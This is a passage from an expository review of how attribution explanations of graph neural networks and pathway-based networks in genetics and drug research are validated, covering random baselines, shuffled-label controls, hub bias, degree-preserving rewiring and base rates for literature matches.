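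Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compare each explanation with random ones instead of judging its raw score alone. They delete edges one at a time in the explainer's order, record the model's output after each deletion, and repeat the process in many random orders. Their pertinence score is the share of points at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than a random order. A value near 0.5 means that the explainer does about as well as chance. Since the random orders also produce unfamiliar graphs, the comparison partly controls for the effect of unfamiliarity on the output.

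They generated about two million explanations with eight explainers, for tasks that classified nodes or edges or predicted numbers for them. For edges, integrated gradients averaged 0.84 to 1.00 on the four types of task. GNNExplainer averaged 0.48 to 0.60, and GraphMask, another mask-based explainer, averaged 0.31 to 0.48. Ties count against the explainer, so a score below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than chance. GNNExplainer did much better on node features, scoring 0.90 for node classification.

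Amara and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about edges, ranking GNNExplainer above the gradient methods. They classified whole graphs and retrained the network, whereas Nerini and colleagues kept the network fixed and did not test whole-graph classification. Brain researchers who classify whole graphs therefore can't adopt either ranking without testing it. They would have to compare the explanations with random ones on their own model, which is close to what *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) recommends wherever explanations serve as scientific evidence.

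Nerini and colleagues deliberately measure whether explanations agree with the model, and they leave validation against domain knowledge to future work. Their comparison also would not expose label signalling. In a version that deleted nodes, the explainer would rank the green node first, and removing it would immediately push the output to 0.5. Few random orders would do so as quickly, so the green node would get an excellent score. Most such tests are designed for explainers applied after training, and *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* describes the evaluation of inherently interpretable GNNs as underdeveloped. A more sensible test for these networks is to leave the highlighted nodes alone and change the rest of the graph. In the first example, recolouring six red nodes is enough to show that the green node did not carry the decision.

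## Gene and drug networks built from the published literature

In genetics and drug research, researchers often build the graph from databases of published findings, such as which proteins bind to each other or which drugs treat which diseases. They train a network on this graph, compute attribution scores, and compare the top-scoring genes or drugs with published findings. The same study can therefore supply an edge in the graph and later appear to confirm the explanation.

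### P-NET and its three controls

P-NET uses the mutations in a tumour's DNA to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread. Its hidden nodes stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways (groups of genes that work together in a process). Its developers connected two nodes only where a database records a relationship between them. P-NET is a feed-forward network rather than a message-passing GNN, so signals move once through its six layers and nodes don't exchange messages with their neighbours. But like GNNs for biological networks, it has edges that come from published knowledge, and a few of its nodes are hubs.

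After the network is trained on 1,013 patients, an explainer called DeepLIFT gives every hidden node an importance score. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) used three controls to find out what these scores mean.

They first retrained the network 50 times from different random starting weights. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original, but some scores changed. In each of the last two layers, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, had shown how this can happen by simulating a small network in which two hidden nodes carried the same information. Over repeated training runs, the two nodes' weights had a correlation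 of −0.79, because whenever the network relied more on one it relied less on the other. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained DTox, a network that predicts drug toxicity, the correlation between the scores of two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

In the second control, the researchers marked every gene as mutated and amplified in all patients whose cancer had spread, and as normal in everyone else. Any single gene was then enough to determine the label, so differences between the nodes' scores could only come from how the nodes were connected. The scores still differed clearly, and the same nodes scored high across runs. On the real data, the top nodes scored far above this background, but many lower-ranked nodes did not.

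The third control was label shuffling, which Adebayo and colleagues had used to test explainers. Esser-Skala and Fortelny kept the real mutations but retrained the networks on random labels to measure how high each node scores when there is nothing to learn. The networks performed at about chance level on new patients (AUC close to 0.5), yet their importance scores were again consistent between runs. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real labels, so about 23% of the variation in the real scores follows a pattern that appears even with random labels. For the perfect inputs, the correlation was 0.25.

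Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the pattern to the nodes' positions. Both the real and the shuffled-label scores rose with a node's reachability (the number of nodes that can send it a signal through paths of any length) and its betweenness (the number of shortest paths that run through it). P-NET adjusts its scores for the number of direct connections, but this isn't enough, because a pathway with only two direct inputs can still draw on hundreds of genes if those inputs are large pathways. With random labels, each gene's mutations will match the labels slightly by chance in the training data, and a node that draws on more genes can pick up more of these matches.

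Frequent mutations, as well as a gene's position in the database, could raise its background score, because the shuffled-label runs keep the real mutations. This might be why the shuffled labels resembled the real results more than the perfect inputs did. The control is useful either way, because neither a gene's position nor its overall mutation rate shows that it helps cancer to spread.

### The androgen receptor and TP53

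Esser-Skala and Fortelny then subtracted each node's shuffled-label score, its background, from its real score. The androgen receptor gene, *AR*, stayed well above its background, which makes sense because male hormones act on prostate cancer through this receptor. *TP53*, a very well-known cancer gene, fell below its background. Someone who had checked the original list against the literature would have accepted both genes.

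This means that P-NET's score for *TP53* is not evidence that the gene has a role in metastasis, though it may still have one. The subtraction is also relative, because the researchers first gave the two sets of scores the same overall distribution. The differences therefore average zero, so whenever some genes rise above their background, others must fall below it.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny support the corrected result for *AR* by citing the prostate cancer literature, although their own controls give reason to doubt this kind of argument. Their other test of the correction is more convincing. They trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers. Before the correction, the correlations between importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, which could easily be mistaken for a discovery about metastasis in general. After it, they ranged from −0.02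 to 0.47. The subtracted scores came from random labels and so contained no information about metastasis, so much of the original similarity was unrelated to metastasis. Subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations, but averaging over 51 networks should have kept this effect small.

Such controls were rare. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 similar models and found that developers had trained only one repeatedly and compared only one with shuffled labels.

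### Random pathways find the same disease genes

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) randomised links instead of labels. They replaced the recorded links in 15 published models that use pathway databases, including graph networks such as PathGNN, with random ones while keeping the networks equally sparse. Over 20 runs of each version, no model predicted significantly better with the real pathways than with random ones, and three predicted significantly worse.

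The versions with random pathways also passed the literature check. In DeepKEGG, a cancer model, 21 of the top 100 features were known tumour genes with real pathways and 20 with random ones. In PINNet, an Alzheimer's model, known Alzheimer's genes stood out in both versions (p < 0.001).

The likely explanation is that the patients' measurements already contain the disease signal, and almost any sparse wiring can pick it up. The match with known genes may then show something true about the genes, but it can't support the claim that a model found them because its structure reflects biology, since a model with a meaningless structure found nearly as many. The figure of 21 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of 100 randomly chosen features would be on the same list of tumour genes.

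### Why message passing can favour hubs

Hubs can also score highly because of how GNNs work. In an October 2026 review, *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim point out that more paths run through a hub, so message passing spreads its information more widely. An explainer that follows the messages will tend to give the hub a high score even if a less connected node is the real cause.

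A star-shaped graph shows the size of the effect. One hub has 50 neighbours, and these have no other edges. Suppose a single untrained layer combines each node's feature with those of its neighbours, and the output is the sum over all nodes. The gradient for node $v$ is then

$$s_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} c_{uv},$$

where $c_{uv}$ is the weight that node $u$ gives to the message from $v$. The result depends on how the layer combines messages.

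| How a node combines messages | Gradient for the hub | Gradient for an outer node | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 51 | 2 | 26 |
| Mean | 25.0 | 0.52 | 48 |
| Graph convolution (divides by the square roots of both nodes' sizes) | 4.97 | 0.60 | 8 |

Averaging makes the imbalance worse here because each outer node averages only its own value and the hub's, so the hub supplies half of the result. The hub scores highest in every row, even though the network is untrained.

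Training can offset this advantage, so a real GNN won't necessarily favour hubs. A high score for a hub may also be correct. Allemailem and colleagues give p53 and AKT as examples of hub proteins that are central to cell survival. The question is whether a hub scores higher than its connections alone would explain.

### Testing GNNs on randomised networks

One way to answer this is to rewire the graph while preserving every node's degree, then retrain the GNN and compute new attribution scores. Each swap takes two edges, A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. Every node keeps the same number of edges, but after thousands of swaps few of the original edges remain. If a gene scores just as high on the rewired graphs, its score did not depend on its particular partners. Allemailem and colleagues write that a prediction and explanation that "hold up" under this randomisation may deserve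 a stronger biological claim. That is right only if "hold up" means doing better on the original graph than on the rewired ones, because an explanation that stays the same after rewiring is evidence that the GNN used degree as a shortcut.

Most of the available experiments compare accuracy rather than attribution scores, and their results are mixed. *Text mining-based word representations for biomedical data analysis and protein-protein interaction networks* trained graph convolutional networks on several cancer datasets and found no substantial difference between the real networks and a version with the same structure but randomly shuffled genes. *On the limits of graph neural networks for the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* used a more thorough design, generating 100 random networks with each of two methods so that it could compare each result with a distribution. Its GNNs were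 not significantly better than a baseline that used only each person's variant of a single gene, *APOE*.

Real edges can matter a great deal for other tasks. *Finetuning Foundation Models for Temporal Clinical Transcriptomics Data* (2026) hid the activity of some genes and had a GNN predict it from the rest. On one dataset, the model accounted for 72% of the variation with the real protein network and 16% with a random network that had the same number of edges. Part of this drop could come from losing the hubs, because matching the total number of edges doesn't by itself preserve each gene's degree.

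### Citing one paper for each gene

Studies of gene networks usually validate a saliency map by citing a paper for each of its top genes. Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*, trained a GNN on a protein network of 6,888 genes to predict whether a breast cancer would spread within five years. The GNN was 76.1% accurate, compared with 74.2% for a random forest that ignored the network. They extended LRP to graphs and listed the 140 most relevant genes for each of 97 test patients.

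The gene *EEF1A1* was on all 97 lists. Chereda and colleagues cite evidence that most breast cancers overproduce it, link four other frequent genes to the disease, and conclude that the method found "relevant key players". But *EEF1A1* appeared whether or not the cancer had spread, and it may score highly simply because it is very active in everyone. Chereda and colleagues' version of LRP divides relevance among genes in proportion to each gene's activity times its positive weights, and they deliberately did not standardise the genes. This gives a gene that is always very active an advantage, much like the watermark in Clark and colleagues' photographs. Retraining on shuffled labels would show whether *EEF1A1* still appears on every list.

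Chereda and colleagues also tried the method on blood vessel cells, where the network had to recognise which samples had received an inflammatory protein. The highlighted genes partly matched gene groups from an earlier analysis. But that analysis used the same measurements, so the match shows that two methods found similar patterns in one dataset.

In *GNNMutation*, Özcan Şimşek, Özgür and Gürgen (2025) trained a graph attention network to recognise people with a cancer diagnosis from DNA in their blood. For each cancer, they compared 1,000 people who had it with 1,000 without cancer. They used integrated gradients to pick the top 20 genes, searched the literature for each one and found that "nearly half" had appeared in earlier studies of the same cancer. They took this as a sign that the network emphasises the right genes, and suggested the remaining genes as new research targets. As with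 Kim and Ye's brain regions, a gene counts in the method's favour whether or not the literature supports it.

The network used mutations in DNA from blood, but the cited papers mostly describe other kinds of measurement. Several report, for example, that a gene is unusually active in tumour tissue. Some of the brain studies have the same mismatch.

There is also a serious problem with the inputs. Özcan Şimşek and colleagues weight each mutated gene by

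$$\text{rf} = \log\big(2 + a/\max(1, b)\big),$$

where $a$ is the number of mutations in the patient's own group and $b$ the number in the other group. The weight for the gene *GABRA3* is 1.18 for someone with breast cancer and 1.03 for someone without cancer. Two people with identical mutations therefore get different inputs because of their diagnoses, which is what the network has to predict. In the main tests, this applied to the test patients as well.

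| Version of the inputs | Accuracy, breast cancer | Accuracy, prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights use each test patient's diagnosis | 90.3% | 87.1% |
| Simulation that tries both possible diagnoses | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Mutation counts that ignore the diagnosis | 55.5% | 56.3% |

A faithful saliency map of the first network could therefore highlight genes whose weights reveal the diagnosis. About half of those genes might still have a published paper about them.

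### How many random genes would find support

It is easy to find a paper that mentions cancer for most studied human genes. In *Every gene can (and possibly will) be associated with cancer*, de Magalhães (2022) counted 17,371 human genes with at least one paper in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and 15,233 of them (87.7%) had a paper that mentioned cancer. In a random sample of 20 of the 17,371 genes, an average of 17.5 would have such a paper. The chance that at least 15 would have one is about 97%, and the chance that all 20 would is about 7%.

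Well-studied genes are even easier to match. Of the 4,186 genes with more than 100 papers, all but three had at least one paper that mentioned cancer. Twenty genes drawn at random from this group would all have such a paper about 99% of the time. This matters because researchers often restrict their graphs to well-studied genes before training. Özcan Şimşek and colleagues, for example, kept only genes found in both a curated collection of gene sets and a database of protein interactions.

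These figures are too high to be a fair benchmark for *GNNMutation*, because it searched for a particular cancer and a paper that mentions cancer may report no link. A fair comparison needs the share of eligible genes that have a supporting paper on that cancer. The study discusses eight such genes for breast cancer. The table shows how often 20 random genes would include at least that many.

| Share of genes with a supporting paper | Average matches out of 20 | Chance of 8 or more |
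|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3% |
| 40% | 8 | 58% |
| 60% | 12 | 98% |

In the first row, eight matches would be good evidence that the list is not random, but in the last row they would be no evidence. As with the brain regions, the result means little until someone measures the base rate. Searching for papers on 100 randomly chosen genes from the same graph, using the same rules, would give a rough estimate.

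*Use of Publication Dynamics to Distinguish Cancer Genes and Bystander Genes*, a reply to de Magalhães, notes that according to the dominant view, a few hundred genes drive cancer and the vast majority are bystanders. If a fixed list contained 500 driver genes, 20 random genes would include 0.6 of them on average, and four or more only about 0.2% of the time. Four matches with this stricter reference would therefore be much stronger evidence than 17 matches with PubMed as a whole.

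### Random gene signatures that predict survival

For breast cancer, showing that the selected genes also predict how patients fare does little to avoid this problem, because unrelated genes can often do so too. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested three gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose combined activity serves as a marker. The signatures were for things that should have nothing to do with the disease: laughter after a meal, the location of skin cells and social defeat in mice. All three predicted survival in a group of 295 patients.

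They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of genes of the same size. About 60% of the published signatures did not predict survival significantly better than random sets, and 23% did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors. Even single genes passed the usual 5% significance threshold 26% of the time, whereas only 5% would be expected to pass if no gene were related to survival. One of the papers behind *GNNMutation*'s list reports that *MED13L* activity correlates with breast cancer survival, but about a quarter of genes would produce that kind of result.

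The cause is confounding by cell division. Tumours with more dividing cells tend to be more dangerous, and cell division affects the activity of many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from healthy tissue and found that 58% of the measured genes were correlated with it in the tumours. Adjusting for the index removed nearly all of the signatures' predictive power. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the confound, because so many other genes are also correlated with cell division.

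*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that high activity of a real signature should predict a worse outcome, not just a different one. Requiring the right direction would halve the number of chance successes. The paper also argues that a real signature should work in several independent groups of patients, whereas a random one will fail. The first point is fair, but the second guards only against patterns that arise by luck in one dataset, not against a shared confound, since tumours in every hospital contain dividing cells. When Venet and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second group of patients, at most 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones.

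These results concern simple statistical scores, but a GNN trained on the same tumours could use the same shortcut. It could predict metastasis from the rate of cell division and spread its attribution over almost any of the thousands of genes that reflect that rate. Many of those genes would already have a paper linking them to survival because they reflect cell division.

### Popular drugs and circular validation

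Drug researchers often use knowledge graphs, which contain several types of nodes (such as drugs, genes and diseases) and edges. A GNN predicts missing edges, such as one linking an existing drug to another disease it might treat. An explainer then highlights the nodes or paths behind the prediction.

These graphs record what people have chosen to study. A popular drug has more edges than an equally useful but neglected one because more laboratories have tested it. Allemailem and colleagues call this literature-popularity bias. A GNN can learn that well-studied drugs and diseases tend to gain new links, and a faithful explanation will then highlight well-studied nodes. Allemailem and colleagues consider this bias harder to correct than a degree shortcut, because neither the graph nor the model records what nobody has studied. Correcting it requires evidence from outside the literature, such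 as a laboratory screen that tests every drug in the same way.

Checking the explanation against another database may not help, because the databases often draw on the same papers. Suppose a paper reports that a drug blocks a protein. One database adds the finding, the GNN trains on it, and the explainer highlights it. The researcher then finds the same link in a second database, which took it from the same paper, and reports independent support. If half of the edges in the training graph also appear in the second database, even edges picked at random from the graph would match 50% of the time on average.

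Allemailem and colleagues propose four rules for such comparisons. Researchers should remove every record used to build or train the model, match nodes and relationships by meaning and not just by name, consult more than one outside source, and compare the overlap with that of random subgraphs whose nodes have similar degrees. Even when a match meets these rules, they classify it as agreement with recorded knowledge and keep it separate from experimental evidence. The rules seem sensible, but nobody has tested the framework they belong to. Allemailem and colleagues ran no models and say they have not calibrated any of the criteria against experimental results.

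### Training on the past and testing on the future

Splitting the data by date is a direct way to keep the answers out of the training data. Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026), in *KG-bench*, built a graph from the June 2021 release of Open Targets, a public database. The graph has 13,004 nodes and includes 996 links between drugs and the diseases they treat. They tuned six GNN architectures on links that appeared by June 2023 and tested them on the June 2024 release. They also merged different forms of the same drug, because a network that learned about sildenafil in training could otherwise get credit for predicting the same thing about sildenafil citrate.

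The best architecture reached an AUC of 0.91 on the later links. This is much better evidence than a random split would give, because the links were not in the training data. But splitting by date doesn't remove the effect of popularity. A drug that gains a new use in 2024 has usually been in trials for years, so the 2021 graph may already connect it to genes and conditions related to that use.

The number of connections a node had seems to have influenced the predictions. In the tests, nodes in true pairs had an average degree of 61, compared with 17 or less for those in the random pairs used as wrong answers. Predictions from one architecture, a graph transformer, also tended to be higher when the drug and disease appeared more often in training (a rank correlation of 0.57).

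However, Wei and colleagues also ran a degree-preserving test, in which they reassigned drugs to diseases at random while keeping the number of links for each drug and each disease. The AUC of all six architectures fell to between 0.45 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. If the number of known treatments were enough to predict new ones, the AUC should have stayed high. Ranking the pairs by degree alone, or using negative examples with the same degrees as the true pairs, would help show how much of the networks' accuracy comes from degree.

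### What the drug explanations highlighted

Wei and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to the graph transformer and checked the scores for faithfulness before discussing any biology. Removing the top-scoring 20% of nodes near a drug and disease lowered performance by 0.155 on average, compared with 0.048 for random nodes. The scores barely correlated with node degree (0.044), so by this measure the explainer was not biased towards hubs.

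The average scores by type of node complicate this result.

| Type of node | Number in the graph | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic area (such as infectious diseases) | 24 | 0.62 |
| Drug type (such as antibodies) | 9 | 0.59 |
| Disease | 9,336 | 0.39 |
| Drug | 1,926 | 0.39 |
| Gene | 726 | 0.39 |

The two node types with the highest scores, therapeutic areas and drug types, are broad categories. There are 24 therapeutic areas for 9,336 diseases, so an area averages at least 389 diseases, and a drug type averages about 214 drugs. These nodes are therefore hubs by design. They make up only 33 of the 13,004 nodes, so a correlation over all nodes could be close to zero even if the explainer scored them much higher than the rest. Random nodes will rarely include them, so the faithfulness test partly compares removing hubs with removing ordinary nodes. Random nodes of similar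 degree would be a fairer comparison.

If the scores are right, the network relied heavily on the type of drug and the type of disease, and less on particular genes. That would be a reasonable way to predict new uses for drugs, but it isn't a biological mechanism.

The paper's main example nevertheless describes a mechanism. The network scored anakinra, an anti-inflammatory drug, at 0.911 as a possible treatment for chronic bronchitis. Wei and colleagues examined 100 paths between the two and found that every one passed through *IL1R1*, the gene for the receptor that anakinra blocks. They say this "validates" the model's recognition of the drug's target. But the graph contained the link between anakinra and its target from the start. If *IL1R1* is the only recorded target for anakinra, every path that leaves the drug through a target must include it, whatever the network has learned.

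The other nodes on the paths can be interpreted quite freely. Two inflammatory genes, *IL1B* and *IL6*, each appeared on 12% of the paths, and the paper connects both to bronchitis. Irritable bowel syndrome appeared on 15%, and the paper lists it among the conditions in which anakinra works, although doctors do not normally treat it with anakinra. The paper uses this node to support the explanation, but a path through an unrelated disease might have been a reason to doubt it.

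Wei and colleagues also cite a patent, absent from the training data, that proposes anakinra for bronchiolitis obliterans syndrome, a different disease of the lower airways. They acknowledge that the patent doesn't show clinical use but regard it as independent support for the mechanism. However, its inventors could have read the same research on anakinra and inflammation that supplied the graph's edges. The researchers also picked this example from the highest-ranked predictions, and they don't report how many of the others could be matched to a patent for a related disease.

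The dated releases would allow a better test of the explanations themselves. For each prediction, a researcher could record which genes the explainer highlights in the 2021 graph and count how many of them gain a link to the disease by 2024. The same count for unhighlighted genes of the same degree would show how many new links to expect from popularity alone.
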